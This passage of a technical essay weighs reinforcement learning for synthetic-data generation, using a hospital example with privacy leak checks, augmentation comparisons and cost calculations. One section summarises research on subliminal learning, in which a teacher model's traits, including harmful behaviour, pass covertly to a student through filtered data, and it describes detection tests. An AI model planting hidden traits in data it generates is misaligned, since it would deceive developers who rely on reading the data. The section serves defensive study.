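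The necessary noise would be too large for the hospital. Replacing one validation patient changes an accuracy by at most 1/150. Suppose the search has 200 outer steps with eight rewards each, 1,600 in total. Adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1600}/150=0.27$ to each reward would give a fairly loose guarantee, with ε of about 4 and a failure allowance of 0.001. Noise of 27 percentage points would hide accuracy differences of one or two points. With 15,000 validation patients, the same guarantee would need noise of only 0.27 points. DP-RFT adds noise to its rewards in this way, and it too depends on many private documents.

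Dwork and colleagues prove that a differentially private procedure also limits overfitting, because its result cannot depend much on any one record. Fewer scores, coarser scores and larger validation sets therefore reduce both overfitting and privacy risk.

The hospital can check for a leak by running a membership attack that tries to distinguish the 150 validation patients from the 150 test patients, using only the synthetic data. Without a leak, the attack's AUC should be about 0.5, with a standard error of 0.033. An AUC above 0.57 would suggest a leak, but a lower one would not rule out a leak affecting a few unusual patients.

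### Traits that readers cannot see

When a language model trains on text from another model, it can pick up preferences that appear nowhere in the text. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Harmful behaviour also passed from teacher to student, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

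Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, found the effect in ordinary sentences. Teacher models that each preferred a particular animal paraphrased 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, and automatic filters removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning or hinted at the animal. Students of the teacher that preferred dolphins chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral teacher did. The difference was 11 points for eagles and below 4 for three other animals. When the sentences being paraphrased insulted dolphins, students still chose dolphins 18 points more often.

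The effect seems to depend on how closely the teacher and student models are related. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that it does not appear when they come from different base models. Gisler and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, because one experiment found transfer between different models, though its texts still contained associations with the trait.

Subliminal learning also depends on the details of training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights. It occurred with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, and was strongest when that set was intermediate in size. It also weakened when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those used in training. In one case, a student mentioned wolves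 in 50 per cent of its answers with the original instructions and in 13 per cent with none. They conclude that subliminal learning is fragile, though a developer who happens to use the right settings could still encounter it.

SEAL and SOAR both start the generator and the learner from the same model, and SEAL trains only a small set of added weights. Subliminal learning can occur under these conditions. Since the two models start with the same traits, the risk is that the learner picks up traits the generator acquired during reinforcement learning. Neither project has shown such a transfer. The hidden patterns that Thrush and colleagues placed in GPT-2 show that a reward can shape effects no reader would notice, but the researchers deliberately rewarded those effects.

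Reading the data is therefore not enough. A better check is to train one copy of the learner on data from the trained generator and another on data from the original generator, then compare their answers to questions unrelated to the task. This comparison can find only the traits that the questions test for.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, developed a test for unknown traits. They fine-tune copies of the same base model on several of a teacher's datasets, each for a different task, and compare the changes in the weights. A hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way each time, while the changes needed for each task should vary. The method therefore favours directions whose average change is large relative to its variance. If three datasets move the model by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 in one direction and by 5, 1 and 9 in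 another, the ratios are 150 and about 0.5. They then exaggerate the most consistent change and read what the model writes. In their experiments, this revealed the teacher's favourite animal, and removing the change suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill.

The method always finds some direction, even when there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It also needs datasets for several tasks, which a generator trained for one task may not be able to produce. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, suggest examining the gradients that the data produce in the learner. In their experiments, these gradients were correlated with the direction they had used to give the teacher its trait. The hospital's tree-based classifier shares no weights with its generator, so this kind of transfer should not affect it, but it could affect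 a language model that the hospital fine-tunes on synthetic doctors' notes.

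## Testing whether reinforcement learning was worth its cost

Suppose the hospital's classifier is 78 per cent accurate when trained on real records alone, and 81 per cent accurate when also trained on data from the trained generator. Reinforcement learning may have produced all, some or none of that three-point gain. To find out how much, the hospital has to train the same classifier in several other ways.

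| Comparison | Explanation of the gain that it tests |
|---|---|
| Data from the generator before reinforcement learning | Any data from this generator would have helped |
| The best data from the untrained generator, chosen by the same score | Selection was enough, without changing the generator |
| Random settings, with as many learner trainings as the search used | Trying many settings was enough |
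| The same computing time spent on the classifier | The classifier needed more tuning or longer training |
| A few more real records | The classifier mainly lacked data |

If data from the untrained generator give 79.5 per cent, the best of its datasets give 80.5, and data from the trained generator give 81, reinforcement learning added half a point over selection. For a fair comparison, the hospital should score as many datasets from the untrained generator as the search scored, which is 1,600 for a search with 200 outer steps and eight datasets per step. Large datasets from one generator hardly differ, so the hospital should also try filtering individual patient records.

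The result of a random search depends partly on chance, as the two random baselines of Ruiz and colleagues showed, so the hospital should run it several times. Extra computing time is also a serious alternative. In SOAR, four times the sampling gave the learner part of the gain without any synthetic questions. The hospital also already has extra real records, because without a reward to compute, it could tune its classifier by cross-validation and train on all 450 records outside the test set. To be worthwhile, the synthetic data must produce a better classifier than this one.

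### Image augmentation as a test case

Researchers have compared learned and simple methods most thoroughly in image augmentation. This makes new training images by altering real ones, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, and keeps the original labels. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) trained a small network, the controller, to choose a set of alterations called a policy. Each policy has five parts, with two operations in each. For every operation, the controller picks one of 16 types, ten strengths and eleven probabilities, which allows about $2.9\times10^{32}$ policies.

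PPO updated the controller. The reward for each recipe was the validation accuracy of a small image classifier trained from scratch with it. For CIFAR-10, each classifier trained for 120 epochs on 4,000 of the 50,000 training images. The controller tried about 15,000 recipes in 5,000 GPU-hours, or about 20 GPU-minutes per recipe. The search took 1,000 GPU-hours for SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, and 15,000 for ImageNet.

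Cubuk and colleagues then merged the five best recipes into one and trained larger networks on all the images. On CIFAR-10, the test error fell from 3.9 to 2.6 per cent for Wide-ResNet-28-10, a standard network, and from 2.7 to 1.5 per cent for the best network. Some of the improvement came from Cutout, an older method that blanks out a square of each image. On its own, Cutout gave errors of 3.1 and 2.3 per cent.

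Cubuk and colleagues also tried random recipes. Twenty of them gave Wide-ResNet-28-10 an average error of 3.1 per cent, the same as Cutout alone, and the best gave 3.0. The learned recipe was clearly better, but it combined the best five of 15,000, and they did not run the same selection on random recipes. The random recipes' errors had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. If all of that variation came from differences between the recipes and was normally distributed, the best of 15,000 would have an error of about 2.7 per cent. Much of it was probably training noise, so random search might have done worse than that. Cubuk and colleagues write that they chose reinforcement learning "out of convenience" and that other search methods would have worked just as well.

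A year later, largely the same team replaced the controller with two numbers in *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019). One number sets how many operations to apply to each image, and the other sets their strength. RandAugment picks the operations at random from a list of 14. A grid search over five settings was enough for CIFAR-10, and eight were enough for CIFAR-100. *TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) removed the search and applies one random operation at a random strength to each image.

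The table gives test accuracies for Wide-ResNet-28-10 on the CIFAR datasets and for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The figures for search compute are Müller and Hutter's estimates, as multiples of the compute used to train the final network.

| Method | Search cost | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 0 | 97.0% | 82.2% | 77.2% |
| AutoAugment | 40–800 | 97.4% | 82.9% | 77.6% |
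| RandAugment | 4–80 | 97.3% | 83.3% | 77.6% |
| TrivialAugment | 0 | 97.5% | 84.3% | 78.1% |

More than half of TrivialAugment's lead over AutoAugment on CIFAR-100 came from a wider range of augmentation strengths, which Müller and Hutter chose by hand. With RandAugment's narrower range, TrivialAugment scored 83.5 per cent, still slightly ahead of the 82.9 per cent they got when they reran AutoAugment's published recipe. They also ran a full grid search over 90 RandAugment settings on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network. RandAugment reached 96.4 per cent after 91 training runs, while TrivialAugment reached 96.6 per cent after one.

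### Why a small search task can mislead

AutoAugment's search used a small network and a few thousand images to save time. In the RandAugment experiments, Cubuk and colleagues trained networks of different widths at different augmentation strengths, with 20 random seeds each. The best strength rose with the width of the network and, more surprisingly, with the number of training images. A search on a small task therefore tends to choose alterations that are too weak for the full task.

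The learned recipe kept its advantage on the small task. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, Wide-ResNet-28-10 scored 87.7 per cent with AutoAugment and 86.8 with RandAugment. With all the images, which was the task that mattered, AutoAugment's lead was only 0.1 points. PPO had apparently found something useful mainly for the small task, which supplied its rewards.

Shortening the training can be even more misleading. Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026), in *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, scored augmentation programs after one epoch and retrained the best from each search method for 20 epochs. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.76 on SVHN, but close to zero on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a ResNet. Yet on CIFAR-10 the one-epoch scores of two different networks had a correlation of 0.85, so a score can be highly repeatable and still fail to predict the result of longer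 training.

They also fine-tuned two language models to write programs with higher one-epoch scores, using supervised training on pairs of programs rather than reinforcement learning. On CIFAR-100, the best one-epoch accuracy rose from about 16 to 25 per cent for both models. But after 20 epochs, the best programs from the fine-tuned models gave 48.7 and 49.1 per cent, compared with 54.4 and 58.3 for the original models. They would have missed this drop if they had not also tested the original models.

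Part of that drop may come from selection. Shrestha and colleagues retrained all ten programs from each original model, but from each fine-tuned model they retrained only the ten programs, out of 270, with the highest one-epoch scores. Because those scores are unreliable, picking the highest favours programs whose scores are too high. The same problem affects their brute-force search, which used 94 GPU-hours to score 6,000 random programs on CIFAR-100 and finished eight points behind the better original model. They note that retraining a random sample of the 6,000 would have separated the effect of selection from the quality of the programs, but they did not do this. Each result also comes from a single random seed.

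### What defenders of learned augmentation replied

Defenders of learned augmentation point out that the simple methods contain a lot of human knowledge. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep AutoAugment*, call earlier methods "not entirely automated" because people had already chosen the flips, crops and Cutout that every image received. Their method builds the whole sequence of operations. It favours operations that align the gradient from altered images with the gradient from validation images, which avoids retraining a network for every candidate. It scored 84.0 per cent on CIFAR-100, close to TrivialAugment's 84.3.

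Marrie, Arbel and colleagues (2023), in *SLACK*, add that people chose the ranges of strengths to suit ordinary photographs. SLACK learns both the operations and their ranges with REINFORCE and a KL penalty. On DomainNet, which includes sketches, paintings and clip art, it averaged 62.8 per cent, against 62.4 for the uniform random policy it started from. Four versions of TrivialAugment scored between 61.9 and 63.0. The best version beat SLACK, but someone unfamiliar with such images might have picked one of the other three.

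There is a good argument for using reinforcement learning when nobody knows which alterations are safe. A random rotation rarely changes what a photograph shows, but a random change to the potassium level in a healthy patient's record could make it look like a dying patient's. So the hospital cannot assume a random baseline will do as well on its records as it did on photographs.

Object detection also remains harder for the simple methods. On COCO, a standard detection benchmark, AutoAugment led RandAugment by 0.2 to 0.3 points of average precision, though it had extra operations designed for detection and its search took about 15,000 GPU-hours. Müller and Hutter found that TrivialAugment did not work for detection without tuning. Even for classification, *Sample-aware RandAugment* (2025) describes its search-free method as only narrowing the gap with search-based ones. The method reached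 78.3 per cent on ImageNet with ResNet-50. Other methods, which *Ctrl-A* (2026) reviews, adjust the augmentation while the final network trains, so they need no separate search task.

### Other optimisers for the same objective

A learned generator can be worthwhile even if PPO is the wrong way to train it. *Population Based Augmentation* (2019) trains several networks in parallel and updates their augmentation settings with an evolutionary method. It matched AutoAugment on CIFAR-10 after five hours on one GPU, a thousandth of the compute used by AutoAugment's search.

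Geng, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning data augmentation policies using augmented random search*, replaced PPO with a method closely related to evolution strategies. The method shifts a recipe's 30 numbers in a random direction and its opposite, scores both versions and moves towards the better one. Wide-ResNet-28-10 reached an error of 2.33 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.68 for AutoAugment. However, the published algorithm computes the reward "on the test set". If that wording is accurate, the reported results are validation scores rather than held-out test scores. Geng and colleagues also repeated the search 100 times with different seeds and settings, and allowed strengths and probabilities that AutoAugment could not choose, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the optimiser.

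Bayesian optimisation uses each trial efficiently, but choosing the next trial also takes time. When Behl and colleagues tuned 54 simulator settings with a small detector, Bayesian optimisation took 18 hours and REINFORCE took one. On a simpler task with rendered shapes, Bayesian optimisation matched AutoSimulate's accuracy and finished in 43 minutes, compared with AutoSimulate's 53. Bayesian optimisation can also start from an expert's guesses, as *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) did with published augmentation settings.

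AutoSimulate replaces most of the retraining with an estimate. Suppose the learner has finished training and the simulator then produces slightly different data with average gradient $g_{\text{train}}$. One step of Newton's method changes the validation loss by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{val}}\approx-\,g_{\text{val}}^{\top}H^{-1}g_{\text{train}},$$

where $g_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient of the validation loss and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. AutoSimulate's most accurate variant leaves out $H$, which reduces the formula to the dot product used in the simplest influence scores. The simulator itself does not have to be differentiable, because a REINFORCE-style update still adjusts its settings.

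If both the generator and the learner are differentiable, policy gradients are unnecessary. In *Generative Teaching Networks* (2019), Such, Rawal and colleagues trained a network to turn random noise into images by backpropagating through the learner's whole training run into the generator. At every outer step they started a new learner with random weights and a randomly chosen architecture, so that the images would work for more than one network. Training diverged when they lengthened the learner's run, even after they mixed in gradients from evolution strategies. Rescaling the weights of both networks stabilized training, and one generator then took eight hours to train on a single GPU. This approach suits images, whose pixels can change gradually, but not discrete data such as diagnoses or words.

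These results suggest a first choice for each kind of problem:

| Generator and learner | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| One to three settings | Grid search |
| Up to a few dozen settings, trials that take hours | Bayesian optimisation |
| Up to a few dozen settings, trials that take seconds | Random search, then an evolution strategy |
| Many parameters, learner trained by gradients | Policy gradient with a separate influence or metagradient reward for each example |
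| Continuous data, generator and learner both differentiable | Backpropagation through both |
| Many parameters, learner not differentiable, trials that take seconds | Policy gradient with measured scores |

If the generator for the hospital's fast classifier has only a dozen settings, random search is the obvious method to try first. Reinforcement learning becomes more attractive if the generator writes whole patient records.

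### An evaluation protocol

Whichever optimiser the hospital uses, it should decide how to test the result before the search begins.

1. Keep the test set out of every reward and every choice, and make it large enough. The hospital's 150 test patients are too few: if two classifiers disagree about 10 per cent of patients, detecting a two-point gain would take about 1,000.
2. Discard the learners from the search. Generate new data from the final generator and train fresh learners with new random seeds, for as long as the hospital would train the classifier it deploys.
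3. Repeat the whole search with several generator seeds. When Marrie and colleagues ran Deep AutoAugment's search four times, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 averaged 83.4 per cent, not the published 84.0.
4. Train a second architecture on the same data. In *A Comparison of Data Augmentation Methods for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a combination of augmentations chosen for one network on sonar images gave a ResNet an average precision of 28.0, while the best single augmentation gave it 44.6. Transfer can also work well: in the experiments of Shrestha and colleagues, the 20-epoch scores of two networks had a correlation of 0.86.
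5. Report accuracy for each patient group, along with the number of test patients in it.
6. Count all the computing time, including failed searches and the tuning of reward weights. Give the simpler methods the same total.
7. Save the generator at regular intervals. After choosing the final version by its validation score, measure the other saved versions on the test set and plot both curves to see whether the later updates helped. Do not then switch to the version with the best test score.

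Repeating the search matters more than retraining the final learner. Suppose results vary between searches with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and retraining a learner on the same data adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The average of sixteen learners trained on data from one search then has a standard error of $\sqrt{1^2+0.5^2/16}\approx1.01$ points. With four learners from each of four searches, it falls to $\sqrt{1^2/4+0.5^2/16}\approx0.52$. A standard error calculated only from the spread among the 16 learners from one search would be 0.125, which is far too small because it omits the variation between searches.

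### A break-even calculation

The money for a search could instead pay for real examples. If a search has $S$ outer steps, $K$ datasets per step and $m$ repeated trainings per dataset, and each training takes $t$ minutes on a computer that costs $c$ per hour, it costs as much as

$$N=\frac{S\,K\,m\,t\,c}{60\,p}$$

real examples at a price of $p$ each.

Suppose the hospital wants to fine-tune a language model on doctors' notes. With 200 outer steps, eight datasets per step and three repeats, the search needs 4,800 training runs. At 15 minutes each, they take 1,200 GPU-hours, which cost $2,400 at $2 an hour. If a specialist charges $12 to check and label a note, the same money buys 200 labelled notes. Four searches with different seeds would cost as much as 800 labelled notes.

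The hospital can use the notes it already has to estimate how much 200 more would help. If it has 300 for training, it can train one model on 100 of them and another on all 300. The second model's improvement over the first is a rough upper limit, because the next 200 notes will usually help less than the 200 already added. The search is worth its cost if it beats the best simple alternative by more than this improvement.

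For the tree-based classifier, 4,800 runs take 80 minutes and cost about $3, so the main cost is staff time. If an engineer spends two weeks on the project at a cost of $6,000, the same money would buy 500 checked records. Reusing the generator spreads this cost. Cubuk and colleagues applied their ImageNet recipe to photographs of cars without a new search, and the error fell from 6.4 to 5.2 per cent.

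At the same rate, one SOAR search would cost roughly $3,000 to $3,800. Since 128 real MATH questions worked at least as well, the search would save money only if suitable questions cost more than about $24 to $30 each.

Results on SVHN, a house-number dataset, allow a comparison between AutoAugment and labelling more images. SVHN has 73,257 main training images and 531,131 easier extra ones. Adding the extra images raised a small network's accuracy from 96.7 to 98.2 per cent, while AutoAugment reached 98.0 per cent with only the main images. At five cents per label, the extra images would cost about $26,600, whereas the 1,000 GPU-hours for AutoAugment's PPO search would cost $2,000. However, RandAugment reached 98.3 per cent on the same main images by tuning just two numbers.
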